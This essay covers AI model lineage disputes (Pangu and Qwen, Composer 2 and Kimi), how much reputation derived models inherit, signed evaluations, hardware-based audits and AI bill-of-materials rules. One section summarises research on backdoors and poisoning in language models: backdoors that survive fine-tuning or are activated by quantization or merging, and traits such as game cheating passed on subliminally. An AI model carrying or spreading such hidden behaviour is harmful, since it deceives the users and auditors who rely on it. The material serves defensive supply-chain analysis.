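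For the other tests, investigators need outside information. ModelDNA assumes that the foundation models in its database are the ancestors, which is usually reasonable. Dates also help, because if Sigstore's log shows that A signed Larch in January and B's model appeared in June, A can't have copied B's release. But the two models may still be siblings, or B may have had an unpublished model before January. Comparing Larch-Contracts with several relatives would help more, since a child's weights are usually closer to its parent's than to its aunt's, though even that comparison may be inconclusive if B trained heavily.

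### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model. A few days later an anonymous group, HonestAGI, claimed in an analysis posted on GitHub that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that Huawei had developed it independently on its own Ascend chips (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, The Star, 2025).

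HonestAGI's main evidence came from measuring how widely the attention weights vary in each layer of the two models. The models' layer-by-layer measurements had a correlation of 0.927. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, HonestAGI's unrelated pairs scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and known derivatives scored above 0.9.

This made the suspicion reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a match between thousands of hidden units. The curve reduces each layer to one number, and two separately trained models could have similar curves if their designs and training methods were similar. The 0.927 correlation was unusual among the pairs HonestAGI measured, but that comparison doesn't give the exact probability of a coincidence. A high correlation also wouldn't show which model came first.

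The other evidence was a copyright notice. According to zhangxinyue (2025) on the technology site TMTPost, Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". In a statement reported in Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei acknowledged that some basic components drew on open-source code. The notice suggests that Huawei used Qwen's code, but a company can run another company's code with weights it trained itself.

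The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder, a technology news site, found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could rerun the analysis during the dispute. The public evidence therefore established a striking similarity and probably some shared code, but neither it nor Huawei's denial established whether Pangu's weights came from Qwen.

A signed lineage record listing no parent would have changed little, because Huawei was already publicly claiming under its own name that the model had none. A bill of materials that listed any Qwen code as a software component would have explained the copyright notice. To support its claim about the weights, Huawei would have needed evidence from the training run, such as signed and timestamped checkpoints going back to the random initialization. An auditor could then have compared the early checkpoints with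 Qwen and replayed some of the training steps between checkpoints.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi

Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. The model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch materials presented Composer 2 as Cursor's own new model and did not mention that it was based on another company's model.

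Accounts differ on who noticed that Cursor's new coding model was built on a Chinese open-source model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model. Another account credits an outside developer who found a model name beginning with "kimi-k2p5" in the service's settings. Such a name is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove ancestry because an engineer can call a model anything, and outsiders could test the model only through Cursor's service.

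The companies' own statements settled the question. Dataconomy reproduces posts from 20 March in which Cursor's Lee Robinson discussed the base model and Kimi said on its official account that it was proud to "provide the foundation". Kimi also said Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said that not mentioning Kimi in the launch post was "a miss".

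These statements confirm the parent model and the permission to use it, but not, independently, how much Cursor changed. Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing work behind the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder reported this as a quarter of the "pretraining", which is a different quantity. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi checkpoint in May and spent 85% of the total computing work on its own later training. Nobody outside the companies can check either share from the models' answers alone.

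A signed lineage record would have made a bigger difference here than in the Pangu dispute, because both companies agreed on the facts. Cursor could have named Kimi K2.5 and its hash at launch, and customers wouldn't have had to learn about it from social media. But Cursor could also have left the record's parent field empty, as most uploaders on Hugging Face do. A record would have forced disclosure only if customers or Moonshot had required Cursor to name a parent or sign a statement that there was none.

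## How much of a base model's reputation should its derivatives inherit?

Once Cursor's customers knew that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, they still had to decide how much of Kimi's record applied to the new model. The answer differs for abilities, safety behaviour and hidden flaws. Researchers have measured how each survives changes to a model, though mostly on models far smaller than Kimi.

### What a derivative keeps

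Quantization seems to reduce a model's general ability modestly. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The 4-bit copy got 51.4% right and the 16-bit copy 58.9%. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once, so quantization may not explain the whole gap.

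Safety behaviour is less durable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that fine-tuning on either of two ordinary, harmless datasets made both of the small models they tested substantially more willing to help with harmful requests.

How much fine-tuning changes a model's safety depends partly on the base model. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared 235 fine-tuned variants of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. Llama's safety was comparatively stable, Qwen's improved a little, Gemma's fell the most, and Mistral's varied the most.

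Derivatives also inherit some weaknesses. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), adversarial prompts (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) developed on a model work better on its fine-tunes than those developed on an unrelated model. So if an adversarial prompt works on Larch, company B should test it on Larch-Contracts.

A model can be vulnerable even if its parent isn't. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* examined 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable, of which 3,765 named a parent. Only 57 of those 3,765 had a parent that was also flagged. The other 3,708 presumably acquired their flaws later, unless the scan missed something in the parent. Even the 57 pairs don't prove inheritance, because the same person may have packaged both models in the same unsafe way. Of the flagged models, 136 had served as the base for 419 derivatives.

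### Do backdoors survive?

Fine-tuning removes some backdoors and leaves others. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a simple backdoor stopped working entirely in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after fine-tuning on clean data, and worked less than 5% of the time in a small Llama model. More sophisticated backdoors persisted. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task. The model scored 91.55% on that task, compared with 91.68% for a fine-tune of a clean base, so ordinary performance tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

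Backdoors can also be introduced during a model's original training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that, in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, one kind survived all the clean training that followed. After the original training, the larger poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean ones 58.3%.

The evidence on whether quantization removes backdoors is mixed. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), backdoors worked more than 90% of the time at every level of precision. Only one of five detection methods found them at full precision, and that method failed on the 8-bit copies. But *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that rounding to 4 bits stopped the backdoor's output in every model it scored. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only three of the six models had reliably produced that output before rounding,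 and the rounding was simpler than the methods publishers use. The paper does not claim that quantization removes backdoors in general.

A flaw in a parent model can also stay dormant until someone changes the model. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when someone merges the model with another. In one test, 8-bit quantization also activated it, but a short round of fine-tuning did not.

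Volunteer C's rounding could therefore leave a backdoor in place, disable it or activate it. Customers can't tell which of these happened from the word "quantized" in a bill of materials.

### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also pick up traits from a model whose weights it never received. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

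1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

In the original work, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's output moves the student closer to the teacher, whatever the output is about.

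Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried more complex traits, always with a shared base:

| Trait | Training data | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Answers to unrelated questions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French when a prompt contains a woman's name | Number lists | French in 23.5% of cases | 0% with a man's name |
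| Cheating at a computer chess game | Number lists | Cheated in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The students never matched their teachers, and some results required training on the teacher's token probabilities instead of only its text. Still, the French rule is a simple backdoor, and it passed through data that contained neither names nor French.

A shared base makes a student model much more likely to pick up its teacher's preferences, though it isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used sets of small models that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed,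 only 19% did, and the median gain among them was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, for three animals.

The effect is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same background instructions as in training. Without those instructions the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, although Tang and colleagues later produced it in a small model by training all the weights. An independent replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), confirmed the effect in Qwen and Gemma but found essentially none in Ministral.

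For Larch-Contracts, this makes the chatbot that drafted B's practice contracts more important. If the chatbot is also a fine-tune of Larch, it could pass on a trait that nobody would notice by reading the contracts, a risk that is much lower if it has a different base. B's bill of materials should therefore name both the chatbot and its base model.

### Four rules for passing on a reputation

Company B's customers could give Larch-Contracts all of Larch's reputation, none of it, or a share that depends on what B changed. They could also test Larch-Contracts and ignore its origin.

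Letting a derivative inherit its base model's full reputation can give a badly misleading picture of the derivative, as the findings on safety behaviour show. It also encourages publishers to name a well-regarded parent whether or not they used it. Full inheritance does have the advantage of needing no work, and readers are already inclined to assume it when they see "built on Larch".

If derivatives inherit no reputation, customers treat Larch-Contracts like a model of unknown origin, so B gains nothing by falsely claiming that ancestry. But if researchers find a backdoor in Larch, customers who follow this rule ignore the best available warning about Larch-Contracts. Customers can instead give bad news about Larch more weight than good news, because a known defect is enough reason to test every derivative, while a good record is only a modest reason to trust one.

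Discounting reputation by the type of change uses more of the evidence. C's rounding should reduce Larch-Contracts' reputation for contract reading less than another round of fine-tuning would. Taraghi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning methods that train an adapter were generally safer than those that train only a hidden prompt.

In practice, though, labels for the method distinguish few models. Of the 49,982 adapter configurations that Taraghi and colleagues collected from Hugging Face, 48,007 used the same method, LoRA. Models trained in the same way can also behave differently. Fraser and colleagues trained one Llama model five times, changing only the random seed, and at one stage of training the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A discount can therefore describe the typical fine-tune but not the particular file that B published.

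Testing a derivative measures that file directly, but there are many files to test. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models. Computing is cheap for models of this size. Schnabl and colleagues paid $0.12 per 100,000 tokens to run an 8-billion-weight model on a GPU, so a test of that length on all 2,700 would cost about $320. Choosing a test that people will accept is harder. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about a fine-tune's safety can change with the benchmark and with the software that judges the answers. Some fine-tuned models gave incoherent replies, which automated judges scored unreliably.

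Knowing a model's ancestry can improve the tests run on it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* mentions a backdoor detector that works less well without the base model's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses the base model to identify traits in a student's adapter without seeing the data that passed them on. A customer who knew that Larch-Contracts came from Larch could use methods like these, which are less useful for a model of unknown origin.

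### A worked example

Customers can use the discounted reputation as a starting estimate and update it with the test result. All the probabilities here are invented. "Sound" means a model does what its publisher claims and has no serious hidden flaw.

Suppose Larch is sound with probability 0.9, and 60% of similar fine-tunes of a sound base stay sound. If fine-tuning never repairs an unsound base, the starting estimate for Larch-Contracts is:

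0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

B's customers then run a test that 95% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones pass. Larch-Contracts passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is sound is now:

(0.54 × 0.95) / (0.54 × 0.95 + 0.46 × 0.20) = 0.513 / 0.605 ≈ 0.85

If the customers knew nothing about its ancestry, they might start at 0.30. The same pass would then give:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.285 / 0.425 ≈ 0.67

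The customers may also doubt B's claim about the parent. If they think the claim is 80% likely to be true, and would otherwise start at 0.30, their estimate is 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.30, or about 0.49.

| Starting point | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance from Larch | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Discount for fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Same discount, ancestry claim 80% likely to be true | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
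| Unknown ancestry | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

Full inheritance does the most damage after a failed test. It leaves customers thinking the model has a better than one-in-three chance of being sound, when the discounted estimate is 7%.

A pass multiplies the odds that a model is sound by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If a model of unknown ancestry passed a second, independent test of the same quality, its probability of being sound would rise to 0.91, which is higher than that of Larch-Contracts after one test. So good testing can replace a missing history. But two tests with similar questions aren't independent, because an unsound model that passes one will probably pass the other.

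Testing is much less useful for hidden flaws. If a test passes 95% of clean models and also 95% of backdoored ones, a pass doesn't change the estimated chance of a backdoor. The poisoned models that matched clean ones on benchmarks suggest that many ordinary tests have this problem. Ancestry therefore matters most for flaws that tests can't find. Test results deserve more weight than ancestry in judging whether a model refuses harmful requests, because tests can measure this behavior and fine-tuning readily changes it.

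Someone also has to estimate the share of fine-tunes that stay sound. If researchers examined 20 fine-tunes of Larch and judged 12 sound, their estimate would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%. Across that range, the probability that Larch-Contracts is sound after a pass could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.93.

### Signing a test result

A customer who relies on a published test score needs to know which file earned it. In a signed evaluation, the tester states the file's hash, the test and the result, and signs all three together. CoSAI's generic property claims cover this case, and parties other than the model's producer can add them as separate attestations. A record for Larch-Contracts, using in-toto's division into subject and predicate, might look like this (with invented values and some required fields left out):

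```json
{ "subject": [ { "name": "larch-contracts",
                 "digest": { "sha256": "b27e…91d0" } } ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:test-result",
  "predicate": {
    "test": "contract-reading, version 2",
    "testHash": "d4c8…07bb",
    "judge": "exact match",
    "temperature": 0.7,
    "runs": 5,
    "meanScore": 0.81,
    "lowestScore": 0.79,
    "highestScore": 0.83 } }
```

The record should include the judge and the settings, because both can change the result. It should also include the number of runs. The same 4-bit Llama model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on MMLU in three of Schnabl and colleagues' set-ups, mostly because the software picks words partly at random. If B could run a test ten times and sign only the best result, the signed score would be genuine but too high.

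Lab A's result for Larch does not cover Larch-Contracts, because A tested a model with different weights and therefore a different hash. Customers may still consider A's score, as in the worked example, but they are making their own guess about B's file and can't hold A responsible for it. Likewise, a poor score for Larch-Contracts does not count as a test result for Larch.

If B tests its own model, customers have to trust B to report the results honestly. They can rerun a public test, but B may have trained on the questions. An outside auditor could keep the questions secret, but then customers have to trust the auditor, and B has to give the auditor its weights if they aren't public.

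### Audits inside trusted hardware

Schnabl and colleagues propose to run the test inside a TEE, so that B and the auditor don't have to show each other anything. For Larch-Contracts, the audit would go like this:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a key pair, and signs a statement of which image it is running.
2. B and the auditor check that statement. B then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
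3. The TEE hashes everything it received and runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither the model nor the test program can tamper with the record.
4. It signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model, test program and questions to one overall score, and publishes this in a transparency log.

Host D could later run the audited file in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that signs each answer together with the score. A customer who received a bad contract summary could then prove which audited model produced it.

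The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at that point meant using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for the ordinary processor alone, and the enclave roughly doubles that cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with TEE support to reduce the overhead to about five times. Each file is audited only once, so even the present cost may be acceptable for a short test, but D couldn't serve customers at this speed.

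Everyone involved must trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Running the same audit on several makers' hardware would let customers choose which maker to trust. But each extra machine would hold B's weights and the secret questions, so a break-in at any of them could expose both. The audit will still miss a backdoor if none of the secret questions contains its trigger.

The design also has a step for quantized models, since the prototype couldn't hold the full model and tested a 4-bit copy instead. A TEE can do the rounding and sign a statement linking the two hashes, which would also settle whether C's file came from B's. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could deploy the full model and offer the 4-bit copy's result as a valid approximation. This passes reputation from child to parent, which is also risky. Their own MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points, and a model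 with a dormant flaw can behave very differently before and after rounding. The linked hashes are sound evidence of ancestry, but the deployed file still needs its own test.

### Who gets the blame?

When customers find a defect in Larch-Contracts, the records help them in different ways depending on where the defect began:

| | All links recorded | Links missing |
|---|---|---|
| Defect already in Larch | Testers find it in the file A signed. A has to answer for it, and every recorded descendant needs a test. | Customers blame B or D, and other derivatives of Larch go untested. |
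| Defect added by B | Testers find it in B's file but not in A's. B has to answer for it, and Larch's other derivatives are in the clear. | Customers may blame "Larch". A can show that the file is not its own, but not who changed it. |

A can clear itself of B's mistakes fairly easily by pointing out that the hash of Larch-Contracts appears in none of its signed manifests. This is convincing if A is known to sign everything it releases, but a missing signature proves little if A has also published unsigned models.

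A base model's producer can't disown a flaw that it passed on to derivatives. Its signature ties it permanently to the original file, and anyone with a copy can test that file for the defect. Signing protects the producer only from blame for other people's files. If a failure began in the producer's own model, the signature is evidence against it, so CoSAI is wrong to claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures" in such cases.

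B still bears some responsibility for a flaw it inherited, because it chose Larch and its customers may reasonably expect it to have tested the result. The records can show where a defect entered, but contracts and courts determine how much B should have checked.

Some defects don't fit the table because they depend on two parties' work. Suppose Larch-Contracts behaves normally until C rounds it to 4 bits. Tests on A's and B's files find nothing, so C appears responsible. An exact rebuild, as Liu and Tsai propose, could clear C and direct investigators to B's weights. Without a record of its inputs, C might be unable to defend itself.

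A and B can also share responsibility for lost safety behaviour. If Larch refuses to help with fraud and Larch-Contracts doesn't, B's fine-tuning caused the change. Yet Taraghi and colleagues found that some base models hold up better than others under the same fine-tuning, so a fragile base may be partly at fault. A few hundred derivatives would give much stronger evidence of this than one bad derivative. If 60% of Larch's fine-tunes keep their safety behaviour and 85% of a competitor's do, A's reputation should reflect the difference. The comparison must allow for who does the fine-tuning, because a popular base probably attracts more beginners.

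### New signers without a record

This assumes that publishers keep the same identity. B could sign a sabotaged model, abandon its account when customers find out, and open a new one the next day. Its new signatures would verify, and nothing would connect them to the old ones.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem for internet communities. Players meet random partners in each round and choose to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1, while two cheats get nothing. Everyone can see the full history of every name. If names are permanent, players can sustain nearly complete cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, a cheat can avoid the punishment by coming back as a newcomer.

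Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues". Established players cheat them some of the time, and the newcomers put up with it until they have a record of their own. Starting again then costs more than a cheat gains. If a share α of players leaves in each round and newcomers replace them, the average score per round is approximately:

1 − α / (2 − α)

With α = 0.1, that is 0.947, so the community loses about 5% of what it could have had with permanent names. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. Honest newcomers suffer most of this loss, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

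The same logic applies to signing identities, since anyone can open another email account and sign with it through Sigstore. Customers therefore shouldn't treat a new identity's lack of a bad record as a good record. This is a reason to start an unknown publisher's model at 0.30 in the worked example, even if most newcomers are honest. A new publisher's dues might include paying for an outside audit, or accepting that customers will run its first models only in isolation or on unimportant work.

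Full inheritance would undo this protection. A cheat returning under a new identity could name Larch as the parent and start with Larch's 0.9 instead of a newcomer's low reputation. The discount should therefore depend on both who made the change and what they changed. If 60% of all Larch fine-tunes stay sound but only 30% of those by first-time signers do, a new signer's model should start at 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3), even with a perfect record of its ancestry.

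Friedman and Resnick also consider charging for each new name. An entry fee would let people trust newcomers immediately, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would exclude poor but honest participants. Volunteer C, who earns nothing from quantizing models, might stop if each new name required a fee.

Their preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary checks a person's real identity, then uses a blind signature to sign a new public key for them without seeing the key. It does this only once per person in each community. OMS accepts ordinary keys, so C could sign models with the matching private key without revealing their real name. C could still sign with other keys, but customers would have reason to distrust those. The scheme would need stricter rules for companies, because a company can get another identifier by setting up a subsidiary.

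Friedman and Resnick assume that everybody sees cheating as soon as it happens, but a model publisher's backdoor may stay hidden for years. A publisher could release forty good models, use the trust they earn to spread a bad one, and keep its reputation long afterwards. They also assume that players don't know when they will leave. A publisher that plans to quit soon has much less to lose, and one that sells its name passes on a good record that the buyer did not earn.

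## Who requires these records, and who has reason to keep them honestly?

Reputation gives a publisher little reason to be honest if it plans to quit or can easily change its name, so a law or a customer's contract may have to provide one. But the official documents that describe AI bills of materials in most detail are only guidance, and the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires little information about a model's ancestry.

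### Guidance from the G7 and CISA

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that its minimum elements for AI "do not create requirements, standards, or legislation" and remain open to revision. It adds that laws in some jurisdictions may already cover certain elements, or may soon do so. ANSSI, the French agency that co-wrote the list, says in its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects changes as AI develops. Ignoring the list does not in itself break any law, but a customer can write the list into a contract.

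CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner agencies, replaces an American list from 2021. It creates no new requirements. It applies to all software, including AI, but has no elements specific to AI. It mentions model cards and data cards as possibly useful and refers readers to the G7 document.

Two of CISA's changes could make records more honest. Authors should now sign their bills of materials and state whether any missing required information is unknown or withheld. Company B could then admit that it was withholding the name of the chatbot that drafted its practice contracts, and customers could treat the bill as incomplete. The signature covers the bill, not the model, and CISA treats checking a bill's accuracy as out of scope.

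CISA's definition of a dependency also fits models poorly. It covers components that another component needs to operate. Larch-Contracts runs without Larch's files, so a bill that followed this definition alone could leave Larch out. The G7 list avoids this by also counting derivation as a dependency.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations such as additions). Suppose lab A trained Larch, a model with 7 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. That would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, so Larch would count.

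The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, lists four main duties for providers:

- Keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems.
- Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

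These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the documentation for other companies, including the model's intended tasks, licence, architecture, number of weights and release date, and the type and provenance of its training data. It does not list a signature, a hash or a parent model. The duty to provide this documentation is also subject to trade secret protection, so A may be able to withhold some details.

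Many providers of open-weight models don't have to supply even this. The first two duties don't apply if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Models with systemic risk aren't exempt, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) says that a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence bans commercial use or requires services with many users to get an extra licence, or if the provider charges for access.

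If Larch qualifies, A has to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption is based on the assumption that open models are already transparent. According to the guidelines, releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal its training data, which is why those two duties remain. Releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal which models it was derived from either, but no remaining duty in Article 53 specifically covers that.

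### When does a modifier become a provider?

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training text. B trained all of Larch's weights, so it would need more than a third as much text as A, or over 5 trillion tokens. If B used 10,000 contracts of 10,000 tokens each, it trained on 100 million tokens, 50,000 times too few.

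If B doesn't know how much computation A used and can't estimate it, the threshold under the guidelines becomes a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. For Larch, B would then reach the threshold at about 0.8 trillion tokens. Good records from A would therefore spare some modifiers from duties that wouldn't apply if A's computation were known.

The other two parties probably have no duties as model providers. Volunteer C's rounding involves no training, and the Act covers only models supplied, whether for payment or free, in the course of a commercial activity. Host D is using a model that A has already put on the market. But if A had clearly excluded the EU from Larch's distribution, and D built the model into a product for sale there, D could become the model's provider. A hub does not become a model's provider just because somebody uploads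 the model there.

Cursor's models may already have reached the threshold, though the guidelines predicted that few modifications would at first. The threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model, or a quarter of the combined total. Cursor attributed about three-quarters of Composer 2's total to its own training. If that figure is right and follows the Commission's way of counting, Cursor would be a provider in the EU.

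Even then, Cursor would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. It would be hard to describe those changes without mentioning Kimi, but the technical documentation goes to authorities and business customers, not to the public. The guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

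| Document | Binding? | Signature | Parent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 minimum elements for AI | No | Recommended for the bill | Recommended in the model's description |
| CISA's 2026 minimum elements | No | Recommended for the bill | No specific element |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires documentation of the system's version and how it relates to previous versions. B could meet this requirement by comparing two releases of its own product, without naming Larch.

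CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation. Under the regulation as adopted in October 2024, this duty applies from 11 December 2027. CISA's description of the duty doesn't mention signatures or parent models.

### What would honest records cost each party?

Lab A has good reasons to sign Larch. Signing takes little effort and lets A show that a faulty derivative isn't its own file. Disclosing a detailed list of training data is riskier, because competitors could learn from it and a copyright owner could use it as evidence in court. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) observe that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and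 lineage as trade secrets. Lineage information will therefore often be missing for the most widely used models.

Company B gains if customers prefer models with a traceable history, and it will learn sooner about defects in Larch. But if it used a rival's model in breach of the licence, an honest record would be a signed admission that it did so. Even with a valid licence, as in Cursor's case, a company may not want customers to know how much of its product came from somebody else.

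Suppose naming the rival's model would cost B €200,000 in lost sales and licence fees, and being caught in a lie would cost it €1 million. If B cares only about money, lying pays as long as the chance of being caught is below 20%. If a contract raised the cost of being caught to €4 million, lying would pay only if that chance were below 5%. Better tests of ancestry would also help, by raising the chance of detection.

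B can also leave the parent field empty, which is safer because nobody can prove an empty field false. A rule that penalizes false statements but allows missing ones would mainly encourage publishers to leave fields blank.

Volunteer C earns nothing from its work, and keeping records would add to that work. An honest record would win C some trust, but most downloaders may never look at it. D can save money by serving a smaller or more heavily compressed model than customers expect, and publishing a hash of the model would make the substitution harder to hide. D gains from honesty only if customers will pay more for a service they can verify or leave one they can't verify.

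### IST's plan for supply and demand

Friedman and Leiserson argue that AI bills of materials have no agreed minimum content and too few customers asking for them. They describe the lack of agreement as a supply problem. CycloneDX and SPDX can already store the information, but without an agreed minimum, customers don't know what to request and software makers don't know what to build.

They propose starting with a short list of details about models and datasets, combined with an ordinary SBOM. It includes a cryptographic identifier for each model and the models it was derived from. They call lineage critical for tracing newly discovered risks, but warn that it may be hard to document after a merge or extensive retraining. If a supplier doesn't know something or won't disclose it, the bill should record the gap as a "known unknown".

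Customers could require a supplier by contract, even before anyone agrees on a format, to keep an inventory of its software, models and data that is good enough to assess a new threat quickly. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software. Customers could also ask specific questions. For example, US government contractors must certify that they don't use hardware components from three particular Chinese companies.

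This would suit recalls well. If researchers found a backdoor in Larch, D's customers would need to know whether their model descended from it, but wouldn't need a full account of B's training. But customers would have to take the supplier's word. Friedman and Leiserson reply that contract law and laws against false claims can limit the risk, though both depend on somebody discovering the lie.

They argue against relying on specification work or legal requirements alone. Specification work could become an academic exercise if nobody needs the result, while early legal requirements could force suppliers to produce a different bill for each customer. They therefore recommend that a neutral nonprofit bring developers, customers and governments together to agree on what the bills should contain, while governments commit to a timetable for making them mandatory.

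Under the memo's model legislation, an official would have 540 days to set the minimum elements and another 180 days to require them in procurement contracts, about two years in all. The official would have to consider 21 possible fields. These include model lineage and an integrity reference, such as a hash, but not a signature.

The memo points to ordinary SBOMs, which had a similar consensus process, as evidence that this approach can work. It cites 88 related standards and regulations, as counted by Cybeats, a company whose co-founder has built an AI bill-of-materials generator. The count is reasonable evidence that agreement can lead to rules, but not that anyone uses the resulting bills. Friedman led much of the US government's SBOM work, so he isn't a neutral judge of its success.

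### Are the G7 elements too vague?

Friedman made a related criticism of the G7 document when it appeared. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, he said that he "liked a lot" of the document's seven clusters, but that many were hard to measure or even to define consistently across organisations. The memo gives security controls and a model's input and output properties as examples. One company might list its security controls in a sentence and another in fifty pages, and software couldn't usefully compare the two.

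He also objected to the title because the document describes the elements as not mandatory. "These aren't the minimum elements," he said in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*. In the same article, Cybeats co-founder Dmitry Raidman disagreed, saying the guidance covered 80 to 90% of what was needed and provided a clear baseline where there had been none.

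Friedman's point about definitions is stronger than his point about the title. CISA's 2026 elements don't create requirements either, but they set out what a bill should contain. A buyer can make voluntary elements mandatory in a contract. It can't fix a vague definition as easily, because its suppliers also have to satisfy other buyers, who may define the element differently.
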